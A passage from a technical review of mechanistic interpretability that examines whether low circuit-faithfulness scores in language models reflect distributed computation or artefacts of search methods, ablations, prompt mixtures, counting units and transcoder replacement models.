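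Some evidence supports the view that a poor circuit score means the computation is spread across many layers. The four circuits come from one model and one method, so a general weakness of the method can't explain why they differ. The tasks rank in the same order by circuit size, preserved accuracy and clustering. The compact circuit for factual questions also fits earlier research that traced factual associations to particular components.

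The method has a weakness that could still produce this pattern, because it affects some tasks more than others. The method models only the MLP blocks and leaves out attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that this is critical for tasks like WinoGrande, where the model has to connect a gap with a noun several words earlier. A circuit without the parts that make this connection would score badly even if the full mechanism were compact. They also set the threshold for a sufficient circuit at 0.9, and none of their language circuits reaches it in any model.

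The accuracy ratio also doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing, so similar ratios on different tasks can describe very different circuits. WinoGrande has two options per question, so guessing is right half the time. If the full model scores 70%, a circuit that only guesses has a ratio of 0.71. A ratio of 0.81 then means an accuracy of about 57%, only a third of the way from guessing to the full model. Modular arithmetic with 113 possible answers can be guessed less than 1% of the time, so a ratio of 0.87 there means the circuit recovers close to 87% of the behaviour.

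Circuit size in this study also grows with model size. The modular arithmetic circuit has 49 features in GPT-2 small and 347 in Llama 70B, while the accuracy ratio falls from 0.97 to 0.82. The Llama 70B circuit is larger and less faithful than the WinoGrande circuit in GPT-2 Large, which has 312 features and a ratio of 0.86. If larger, less faithful circuits indicate more distributed computation, then arithmetic in Llama 70B would be more distributed than language in GPT-2 Large. That may be true, but the larger model's transcoders also provided more features to select from, 65,536 against 6,144.

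In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) interpreted an even lower score more cautiously. They studied sentences that are ambiguous up to a certain word. After "The guitarist knew the song", a full stop makes the song the object of "knew", whereas "was" makes it the subject of a new clause. They looked for the features that determine the choice between such continuations in Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. They took these features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features.

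For sentences like this one, the Gemma circuit had 179 features and a faithfulness of only 0.07, and the Pythia circuit had 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20. Hanna and Mueller concluded that the circuits were missing many features. They did not infer that the computation was spread over many layers. They had chosen the cut-off partly so they could label every feature by hand and fit the circuit on a page. Getting close to a faithfulness of 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. This is reasonable evidence that many features contribute, although many hundreds would be at most about 3% of the 32,768 features in one of Pythia's autoencoders.

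Even a circuit with few features and a faithfulness of 0.07 can contain features that change the outcome, at least when an experimenter intervenes on them strongly. In Gemma, switching off the features that detect subjects and clause-taking verbs and forcing on those that detect objects reversed the model's preference. The probability of a full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, and that of "was" fell to one in a billion. Forcing the same number of random features had no such effect.

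### A low score may be the fault of the search

A search gives a lower bound on how closely the best circuit of a given size can match the model's behaviour. If one method finds a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.3, another may find one of the same size with 0.8, and no method tests every possible circuit.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* directly compares EAP and EAP-IG. Both methods ranked the edges of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same prompts, and each circuit kept the top 5%. In the entity binding task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, such as the key in box D and the rose in box C, and the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "key". In sequence completion, a form of induction, a list of names repeats and the model has to supply the next one.

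| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, entity binding | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, sequence completion | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, IOI | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Llama, entity binding | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Llama, sequence completion | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.51 | 1.06 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The choice of method changes which tasks look distributed, even within the same model. With EAP, entity binding in Qwen scores 0.25 and sequence completion scores 0.52, so entity binding seems far more distributed. With EAP-IG, the order is reversed. In Llama, switching from EAP to EAP-IG moves IOI from second worst to best, although arithmetic stays where it was.

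EAP-IG doesn't always find the best circuit either. The same study also ran each search after replacing half of the 600 prompts with prompts from another task. For entity binding in Llama, EAP-IG's score rose from 0.60 with only entity binding prompts to 0.75 when half were IOI prompts and 0.79 when half were sequence completion prompts. With EAP in Qwen, the corresponding increase was from 0.25 to 0.62 and 0.64. A better circuit of the same size therefore existed in each case, but the search missed it when it used twice as many entity binding prompts. I see no reason to expect this if the low score reflected the model rather than the ranking.

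The most direct method, ablating each edge and recording the effect, is computationally feasible only in small models. In GPT-2 small, it gave a 5% circuit with a faithfulness of 0.82 on IOI, compared with 0.63 for EAP-IG. On sequence completion it did slightly worse, with 0.56 against 0.60. These runs used 200 prompts instead of 600, so the size of the differences isn't reliable, but the results don't suggest that one method is best for every task.

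After scoring the edges, an experimenter still has to choose which ones to keep. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used EAP-IG scores and changed only how the edges were chosen. The usual greedy method starts at the logits and works backwards, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edges into components that are already in the circuit. They replaced it with integer linear programming, which looks for the connected set of edges with the highest total score. This clearly raised the total score but made little difference to faithfulness. They suspect that the attribution scores differ from the edges' true importance, in which case even the circuit with the highest possible total score could be a poor one.

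Nikankin and colleagues also recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the prompts and dropped edges whose sign was uncertain. For IOI in Qwen2.5 0.5B, this filter raised the CMD on the validation prompts from 0.025 to 0.285, about eleven times as far from the ideal, but improved the CPR from 2.26 to 2.62. A reader who saw only the CMD figures could easily take the second circuit as evidence of distributed computation, even though the model and task were the same.

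### A low score may depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues kept the published IOI circuit fixed and varied the test. Besides the effects of edge ablation and the order of averaging, they found several other choices that moved the score:

- Replacing the mean activation with the activation from one prompt lowered the score. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated components but not when they ablated edges.
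- Ablating at every token position, and not just at the positions that the circuit leaves out, lowered it.
- Taking the mean over more prompts with unrelated names raised it.
- Prompts that mention the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John") scored higher than prompts that mention the recipient first.

The circuit's published score of 87% was measured with one combination of these choices. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were the same. A score of 0.5 in one study and 0.9 in another may therefore reflect different tests rather than different kinds of computation.

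Whether zero ablation or mean ablation is the fairer test depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Under zero ablation, unlike mean ablation, the circuit also has to establish that the next word should be a name. A circuit that scores badly under zero ablation may therefore explain accurately how the model chooses between names, without fully explaining how it handles the whole sentence.

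The matched prompt also defines the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the matched IOI prompt contains a random name, the circuit has to prefer the right name over the random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

If a computation uses many parts, small circuits should score poorly under every reasonable ablation. If a circuit scores poorly under one ablation but well under another, the difference gives a clue to what the circuit lacks. For example, if the score falls only when the experimenter ablates every token position, the circuit probably needs information from positions it leaves out, and adding parts from other layers may not help.

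### Mixed prompts and mismatched prompts

If half the prompts use one mechanism and half use another, one might expect a small circuit to do badly on both, because it has to divide its edges between them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this by mixing tasks on purpose. These are the results for GPT-2 small with EAP-IG, again at 5% of the edges:

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on sequence completion |
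|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequence completion only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The circuit found from mixed prompts matched the IOI circuit on IOI and slightly beat the sequence completion circuit on sequence completion. But in 16 of the other 19 combinations of tasks, models and methods, the mixed circuit scored lower on at least one task than the circuit found from that task alone. The drop was mostly small (at most 0.12 in 11 of the 16), so a circuit can score fairly well even when it combines two mechanisms.

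Of the mixed circuit's edges, 27% were in both single-task circuits, 39% only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence completion circuit and 2% in neither. So it shared about two thirds of its edges, or 3.3% of the model's total, with the IOI circuit, yet it scored as high on IOI as that circuit did. This suggests that many edges in the original IOI circuit, which contained 5% of the model's edges, weren't needed for IOI, which helps to explain how the mixed circuit could do both tasks.

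Pooling prompts that use different mechanisms can also distort circuit size. Suppose two mechanisms each need 3% of the edges and share a third of them. The smallest faithful circuit for the pooled prompts will contain about 5% of the edges, although neither mechanism uses more than 3%. The larger figure comes from combining the two mechanisms and doesn't show that either computation is more distributed.

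The largest drop in score came from running EAP on a mixture of arithmetic and entity-binding prompts in Llama. The resulting circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding, compared with 0.92 and 0.49 for circuits found on each task alone. The proportions of the mixture also matter. With EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the IOI circuit's score when IOI made up 30% of the prompts, and matched it at 40%. If the model uses a mechanism for only a few prompts, averaging over all the prompts could easily leave that mechanism's edges out of the circuit.

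Low scores were much more common when the circuit and the test prompts did not match. For example, the sequence completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI. If the computation were widely distributed, a small circuit would recover very little of it and should score near zero. A score well below zero means that the circuit pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and incompleteness alone does not explain that.

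Prompts for a single task can differ enough to cause the same problem. In one test, Qwen read a list of eight objects in eight boxes and had to name the contents of one box. The circuit found with prompts about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Across 136 pairs of prompt types, both circuits worked on the other type in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. A circuit counted as failing only if its faithfulness dropped by more than resampling the test prompts could produce. A poor score on a varied test set may therefore mean that the circuit explains some prompts well and others hardly at all.

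### Ratios with a small denominator

A circuit's faithfulness score is the logit difference it recovers divided by the gap in logit difference between the full model and the fully ablated one. An error of 0.2 in the circuit's logit difference changes the score by about 0.06 when that gap is 3.5, but by 1 when the gap is only 0.2.

On single prompts the gap is often small, because the model may have almost no preference between the two answers. Miller and colleagues use a version of the score without a baseline, so they divide by the model's own logit difference. If that difference is 0.01 on some prompt and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%. Outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent can therefore arise even when the circuit's behaviour is unremarkable. Even the scores for the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points.

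Hanna and Mueller calculated a ratio for each sentence and averaged the results. They chose their 24 sentences of each type for being ambiguous, so the model may be nearly undecided on some, which could make those ratios very large. For sentences like "After the politician signed the bill", where the two continuations are a comma and "was", the Pythia circuit's average was 3.48. One outlier could produce that average, since 23 ratios of 0.15 and one of 80 would also average 3.48. Hanna and Mueller instead attribute the score to the circuit lacking features that favour the comma, and support this by noting that faithfulness approached 1 as they added features. But that would happen under either explanation, because every ratio comes closer to 1 as the circuit comes to resemble the full model. The median, or the ratio of the averages, would help to decide between the two.

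In the same study, Hanna and Mueller also ranked features by their effect on the difference between two probabilities but measured faithfulness with the difference between two logits. A feature that changes a probability from 0.001 to 0.002 has almost no effect on the first measure but a considerable effect on the second. This may be why some features are missing from the 0.07 circuit.

Averaging first doesn't always solve the problem. In one version of the entity binding task in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the boxes have colours instead of letters. With two boxes, Qwen got 57% of these prompts right, not much better than guessing. Its average score was almost the same as the fully ablated model's, so the denominator was close to zero. The circuit from these prompts had a faithfulness of 0.57 on them, while a circuit from the version with letters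 scored 2.49. Faithfulness could differ by as much as 122 percentage points between two resamples of the same 200 test prompts, compared with about 6 for a typical prompt type. The study rightly leaves this comparison out of its results.

### Benchmark scores by task and model

Comparisons on a shared benchmark avoid some of these problems because everyone uses the same prompts, matched prompts and formula. The table lists the CMD that Nikankin and colleagues report for the greedy EAP-IG baseline (0 is best) and the accuracy that Mueller and colleagues report for the models.

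| Task | Model | CMD, public test set | CMD, validation set | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.031 | 0.041 | 92% |
| IOI | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.037 | 0.025 | 99% |
| IOI | Gemma 2 2B | 0.066 | 0.056 | 82% |
| Colour questions | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.185 | 0.140 | 100% |
| Colour questions | Gemma 2 2B | 0.088 | 0.123 | 100% |
| Easy science questions | Gemma 2 2B | 0.046 | 0.042 | 79% |

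Qwen and Gemma both answer the colour questions perfectly, but Qwen's CMD is twice Gemma's on the public test set. Much of this difference could come from how the prompts were split, so it may not show that Qwen's computation is more distributed. The gap shrinks from 0.097 on the public test set to 0.017 on the validation set, and the colour task has only 260 prompts across training, validation and both test sets, while IOI has 40,000.

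The choice of edges also affects the score. On the validation set, the best combination of edge choices for Gemma reduced its CMD for the colour questions from 0.123 to 0.059, while the best one for Qwen reduced its CMD only from 0.140 to 0.135. Each result is the best of eight combinations on a small set of prompts, so together they are weak evidence of a gap between the models. The combination that Nikankin and colleagues chose for the public test set changed Qwen's score there from 0.185 to 0.182 and made Gemma's slightly worse.

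Gemma's CMDs on different tasks are hard to reconcile with the idea that a high CMD means a more distributed computation. The colour questions give the answer in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). The science questions use the same multiple-choice format and also require school knowledge, yet they have the lower CMD. Gemma could conceivably answer them with a more compact mechanism, but this would need better evidence than a CMD.

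A CMD of 0.185 can also come from quite different faithfulness curves. If faithfulness rises in a straight line from 0 and reaches 1 at 37% of the edges, the CMD is 0.185. If it reaches 1 at 5% of the edges, rises to 1.34 at 50% and returns to 1 at 100%, the CMD is about 0.187. In the first case, only large circuits match the model's behaviour. In the second, a small circuit matches it and larger ones overshoot, perhaps because they still lack the heads that lower the score. Only the first curve gives any support to the idea that the computation uses many parts.

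Scores from different papers need even more care. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, the organisers' report on the same competition gives EAP-IG a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. For the same named method, model, task and benchmark, the baseline of Nikankin and colleagues has a CPR of 5.62 and a CMD of 0.066. One possible reason is the test set, since the private one contains names and objects that don't occur in the public training and test sets. Another is that the name EAP-IG covers more than one implementation. Anyone comparing two models by their published CMD figures should at least check that both figures come from the same prompts, the same way of ranking and choosing edges, and the same circuit sizes.

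### From many parts to many layers

Even if the low score holds up and the model really does need a large share of its edges for a task, those edges could lie in a few layers. In GPT-2 small, 3,135 edges connect the starting vectors, the components of the first four layers and the logits. These are 9.6% of the model's edges, in only a third of its layers. A head in layer l has three inputs, each of which receives 1 + 13l edges, so the heads account for 2,952 of the 3,135 edges. The MLP blocks account for 130 and the logits for 53. The relay with one head per layer, by contrast, runs through the whole model with 13 edges, or 0.04%.

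The formula for faithfulness and the count of edges do not include which layers the edges connect. A score alone, including CPR or CMD, therefore does not show how the computation is spread across layers.

The clustering measure of Uddin and colleagues doesn't show whether a computation is spread across many layers, because it groups features by how strongly they connect, regardless of layer. Hanna and Mueller do have evidence about depth, but it comes from where features sit in their circuit, not from the circuit's faithfulness score. In Pythia, most features in the embeddings and the first two layers detect particular words, while features in the upper layers detect subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. This suggests that the computation happens in stages. Hanna and Mueller could have seen this pattern with a faithfulness of 0.2 or 0.9, provided that the features they found are typical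 of the ones they missed.

The table sets out what each explanation of a poor score predicts and how to test it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed a better circuit | Another method or another sample of prompts finds a better circuit of the same size | Run several attribution methods, with direct ablation where it is affordable, and keep the best circuit |
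| The ablation did extra damage or set a larger task | The score of the same circuit changes with the inserted values, the matched prompts or the token positions | Test one fixed circuit under several ablations |
| The circuit and the test prompts use different mechanisms | The circuit does well on some types of prompt and badly, or below zero, on others | Score each type separately and search again within each |
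| The search averaged away a rare mechanism | Only the less common type of prompt scores badly | Vary the proportions of the mixture |
| The denominator is too small | A few prompts dominate the average, and resampling changes it greatly | Report the raw logit differences, the median and the ratio of the averages |
| The circuit overshoots | CMD is high although small circuits have a faithfulness near 1 | Plot the whole faithfulness curve |
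| The available parts leave out some of the mechanism | The score stays low even with every available part included | Score the circuit that contains all of them |
| The model uses many parts in a few layers | The score stays low after all the checks above, but most of the effect comes from a few layers | Measure the effect of each layer and calculate the depth spread |
| The model uses many parts in many layers | The score stays low after all the checks above, and many layers each have a sizeable effect | Make the same measurements, and also ablate groups of layers together |

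## Does the answer change with the parts that are counted?

The size of a circuit depends heavily on the unit in which the experimenter counts it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched Gemma 2 2B for circuits for the same six tasks with three different units. The average circuits had these sizes:

| Unit | Units in the model | Units in the average circuit | Share |
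|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 234 | about 23 | 10% |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 2,242 | 0.9% |
| Learned features | 425,984 | 226 | 0.05% |

By percentage, the circuit of heads and blocks is almost 200 times as large as the circuit of learned features. The percentages also don't account for how much each unit contains. About 22 of the 23 components in the circuit of heads and blocks are MLP blocks, each with 9,216 neurons. This circuit therefore has 10% of the model's components but about 200,000 neurons, more than 80% of the model's total.

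Learned features come from sparse autoencoders or transcoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features. A transcoder, the subject of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), imitates part of the model, usually an MLP block, by predicting that part's output from its input. Li and Subramani used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so their features also cover what the attention heads have added, whereas the neurons belong only to the MLP blocks.

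### Components recur across prompts, but neurons vary

The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. Li and Subramani tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the units and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of units in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

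They ranked the units with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which resembles EAP but treats the model's nonlinear operations as linear when it computes the slopes. They then measured three properties:

- Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when they zero-ablate the task's circuit than when they zero-ablate a random set of the same size and mix, as a share of its full accuracy.
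- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Average specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

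The component circuits were similar across prompts but also across tasks. Li and Subramani found that, with EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit reduced a task's accuracy about as much as ablating its own. The circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, meaning that 56% of the components in either circuit were in both. In Gemma 2 2B, a unit as coarse as the MLP block almost guarantees a high overlap, because any two sets of 22 of the 26 blocks share at least 18.

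In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. One of the heads directs 76% of its attention from the last position to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. The other two attend to whichever tokens matter in the current task, such as the digits in addition or the names in IOI. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence that the shared components do general-purpose work. The circuits were generally not specific to their tasks, but addition was a partial exception. Ablating the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

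A circuit that recurs across prompts doesn't show that the model can do the task. Li and Subramani also followed OLMo 2 1B through its training, using a stricter threshold that required a component to appear for 95% of prompts. Reuse was highest, at 44 to 67%, in the first 32 billion tokens of training, when the model's accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks was still no better than guessing. Reuse then fell over most of the remaining training.

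Neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to their tasks and hardly overlapped, except between the easy and hard science questions, but only about 4% of a typical prompt's neurons belonged to the task's circuit. Because so few neurons recurred, circuit size depended heavily on the recurrence threshold. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear for three quarters of the prompts instead of half, the circuits shrank by a factor of 5 to 10. A task's neuron circuit may therefore be small because few neurons recur, even if the model uses many on each prompt.

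The IOI task shows why neurons and features can vary between prompts even when the algorithm does not. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If one feature stands for "Mary" and another for "John", the same procedure will use different features on different prompts, although a search over attention heads would find the same name movers each time.

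The feature circuits were as specific as the neuron circuits and about as necessary, with a tenth as many units. Some of this difference in size comes from the selection rule. Most features are inactive on any one prompt, so Li and Subramani kept the top 10% of the features that received a score, about 1,100 to 3,100 per prompt. For neurons, they kept 10% of the total, about 24,000. The feature circuits also had help from the part of the activations that the sparse autoencoder doesn't reproduce. This remainder isn't included in the count, and the experiment left it in place during every ablation. It accounted for 6% of the variance in the first layer and 53% in layer 22.

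### Depth profiles depend on the cut-off

The same experiments show that the layers a circuit occupies can change with its size. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, ranked by EAP-IG, the circuits lay mostly in the early and middle layers, except for addition in the Gemma models. As they kept more components, up to 30%, the circuits spread more evenly over the layers in every model.

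In Gemma 2 2B, the top 1% consists of three components, which can occupy at most three layers. The top 10% consists of 24 components, of which 20 to 24 are MLP blocks. Each of the model's 26 layers has one MLP block, so this larger circuit must span at least 20 layers. The same ranking therefore supports either the claim that the computation occupies at most three layers or the claim that it occupies at least 20, depending on the cutoff.

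The choice of parts also complicates comparisons between models. At the 10% cut-off, the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models were closer to an even spread over depth (average differences of 0.15 and 0.11) than those in the Llama and Qwen models (0.28 to 0.31). But Gemma has only 8 heads per layer, compared with 24 in Llama 3.2 3B and 32 in Qwen3 4B, so its MLP blocks are a much larger share of the available components and can fill almost the whole circuit. The more even spread may therefore reflect Gemma's smaller number of heads rather than more evenly distributed computation.

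The answer also depends on the ranking method. Component circuits generally lay earliest in the model when found with EAP-IG and latest when found with RelP. With EAP-IG, the neuron circuit was earlier than the component circuit in only 3 of the 30 model-task combinations. The two methods' component circuits for the *same* task overlapped by 0.23 on average, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for *different* tasks. At this level of detail, the contents of a circuit depend more on the method than on the task, so a depth profile from one method is weak evidence about where in the model the computation happens.

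### Two hundred neurons or 100,000 edges

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenge the common belief that neurons are a poor unit for circuits because each concept involves too many of them. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, ranking the units on 300 pairs of prompts and testing the circuits on 40 other pairs with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated.

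The main change was to count the MLP neurons themselves, whereas earlier comparisons had treated each number in a block's output as a neuron. A single neuron can change thousands of output numbers, so a circuit made of outputs may need thousands of units to capture the effect of one neuron. In the experiment, counting neurons instead of outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

With integrated gradients as the ranking method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Using RelP instead closed the gap. A circuit of about 200 neurons then had near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

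The tenfold difference that Li and Subramani found between neurons and features does not directly contradict this result, because the two studies chose their circuits differently. Arora and colleagues increased the size of each circuit until it was faithful, whereas Li and Subramani fixed a percentage and kept the units that recurred. The studies also used different models, and the closest match in Arora and colleagues' study was with features of MLP outputs rather than of the residual stream. Comparing sizes at equal faithfulness, as Arora and colleagues did, is the better way to find out which unit gives the smaller circuit, but their main test covers only one simple grammatical task.

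The experiment doesn't count or ablate attention heads, so the 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The model needs attention to complete "The athlete that the managers like" correctly, because the next verb must agree with "athlete", several words back. Arora and colleagues also count a neuron separately at each token position, so the circuit may contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons.

Counting edges, the connections between neurons, gives a much larger number. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which can form up to 499,500 pairs, and ranked the edges between them. They had to keep about 100,000 edges to exceed a faithfulness of 0.8. A reader could therefore describe subject-verb agreement in this model as a circuit of 200 neurons or a circuit of about 100,000 edges.

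Small neuron circuits can also run through the whole depth of the model. Arora and colleagues traced how an instruction-tuned version of the same model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their search found 257 neurons with high scores, and they sorted 23 that had clear meanings into six groups. The neurons for Dallas are in layers 0 and 5, those for Texas in layers 6 and 21, those that promote capitals in general in layers 17 to 23, and those that promote "Austin" in layers 30 and 31, the last two. Turning down the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state. Even so, the model still needs the earlier layers to work out which state the question is about.

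### Counting token positions separately

A transformer runs every component once at each token position, so one edge in a ten-token prompt stands for ten connections. Most automatic searches add up an edge's scores over all positions, then keep the edge at every position or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of error that this practice causes. An edge with a score of 5 at one position and −5 at another gets a total of zero, although it matters at both. An edge with a score of 0.6 at each of ten positions gets a total of 6 and outranks an edge with a score of 5 at a single position.

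These errors are common enough to change a circuit. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges for IOI in GPT-2 small with and without cancellation between positions, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed. When they changed only the sample of prompts, 3.9% differed. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position, instead of by the sum of the absolute scores, changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% for a change of prompts.

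Their own method scores each edge separately at each position and adds the connections that attention heads use to move information between positions. They tested it in GPT-2 small on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". The position-aware circuits were about as faithful as the ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

Part of a gain like this comes from how connections are counted. Suppose a circuit has 300 edges that each matter at only one position in a ten-token prompt. A search that ignores position keeps each edge at all ten positions, which makes 3,000 connections, while a position-aware search can keep 300, although the model does the same computation. The rest comes from ranking edges more accurately, which can find edges that the search that ignores position misses.

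Haklay and colleagues handle prompts of different lengths by grouping the tokens into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another are both labelled as the subject, so they occupy the same position in the circuit. The number of edges therefore also depends on how finely the researchers divide the prompt.

### Parts that stay on without being counted

A count of parts can look small because the experimenter never switched off most of the model. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven models, from GPT-2 small to models with 7 billion parameters, close parentheses in code. After a line such as "print(str(str(123", the model should produce three closing parentheses, which form a single token. The task had four versions, with one to four parentheses to close.

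Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit for each version, but only among attention heads. They kept every MLP block, because searching those too would have taken too much compute, so even a circuit with one head includes all of them. The number of heads shows how much of the attention computation the model needs when the MLP blocks work normally. It can't show that the model's computation as a whole is concentrated, since the MLP blocks may do a large share of it in every layer.

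Other results from Rai and colleagues suggest that the MLP blocks do take part. They translated the output of individual heads and neurons directly into logits and checked whether the right number of parentheses scored highest among the four options. In CodeLlama 7B, 34 heads and 858 MLP neurons each gave the right number the highest score at least 70% of the time on at least one version of the task. This test shows which answer each part promotes, but not how much the model depends on that part. Amplifying the best neurons gave little or no improvement, whereas amplifying a few heads raised some models' accuracy from 0% to about 100%.

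One head in CodeLlama was almost always right on all four versions, which is better than the full model's average of 96%. But the head is in layer 30 of a model whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, so 30 earlier layers have already revised the vectors it works with. The test measures what the head contributes to the answer and doesn't count the earlier computation that prepared its input, so the result doesn't show that a single head balances the parentheses.

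### When the explanation has fewer steps than the model

The preceding examples all count parts of the original model or features of its activations. With transcoders, researchers instead trace the circuit through a replacement model, in which learned features replace the MLP blocks. A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. This makes circuits shorter, because one feature can do what the original model does with similar features in several layers. The shorter circuit can also leave out steps that the original model takes.

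A small invented model shows how. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is 0 or 1. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Layer 1 computes two intermediate results:

p = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

q = ReLU(c − d) + ReLU(d − c)

So p is 1 if a and b differ, and q is 1 if c and d differ. Layer 2 then computes

answer = ReLU(p + q − 1)

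which is 1 only if both p and q are 1. The model has five neurons and needs two steps.

A cross-layer transcoder has to reproduce p and q after layer 1 and the answer after layer 2. It could do this by copying the five neurons. Of the 16 possible inputs, four would then activate three features, eight would activate one, and four would activate none, for an average of 1.25 active features per input.

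It could also use twelve features that all read the inputs directly, one for each input on which p or q is 1. For a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, d = 0, the feature would be

ReLU(a + c − b − d − 1)

This feature is active only on that input, and it contributes 1 to p, 1 to q and 1 directly to the answer. Twelve of the 16 inputs activate exactly one feature and the other four activate none, so the average number of active features falls to 0.75. Researchers usually train transcoders with a penalty on active features, which favours the second solution. On any input with the answer 1, the resulting explanation has one feature and one step, whereas the model uses three neurons in two layers.

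*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this kind of rewriting in a Boolean toy model whose workings were known. The transcoders turned deep, multi-step circuits into sums of shallow, single-step ones, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. Single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. When they do, at least one of the circuits must be misleading, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

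Testing the replacement model on new inputs may not reveal the problem. Lange, who worked on the toy model, points out that one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and both will be correct for any two numbers. In the invented example, the two solutions give the same answer even when the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. Lange also argues that no one-layer transcoder can be faithful to the toy model, because the real circuit has two separate steps.

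Transcoders that cover a single layer have less room to diverge from the model, since each has to match the model's true state before the next one takes over. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that they can still learn a mechanism the model lacks. It uses a one-layer model that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. When Olah made 5% of the training data one repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learned a feature for that exact input, although the model processes it like any other. The transcoder learned this feature because activating one feature instead of three reduced its sparsity penalty.

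Olah largely removed this feature by also training the transcoder to match how sensitive each of the model's outputs is to each input. In the original model, the first output responds only to the first input, but the false feature made the transcoder's first output respond to the second and third as well. Olah calls the results very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where many features share the same neurons.

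One reply to these worries is that researchers can test the replacement model's circuits by intervening on the original model, so they don't have to trust the replacement. Arora and colleagues, for example, use simplified operations only to rank neurons, then measure faithfulness and steer the neurons in the unmodified model. This reply is strong when the intervention would have different results under the two explanations, but some interventions would have the same result under both.

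We can consider the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, d = 0 in the invented model again. The shallow explanation predicts that the answer will be 0 without its one active feature. An experimenter can test this by subtracting the feature's contributions to p and q from the original model after layer 1. The answer falls from 1 to 0, so the shallow explanation passes the test, even though it is wrong about how the model computes the answer. Setting only p to 0 would expose the error. The original model's answer again falls to 0, but the shallow explanation predicts that it will stay at 1, because in that explanation the answer comes directly from the inputs, not through p.

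## Can a small circuit suffice while the model also relies on other parts?

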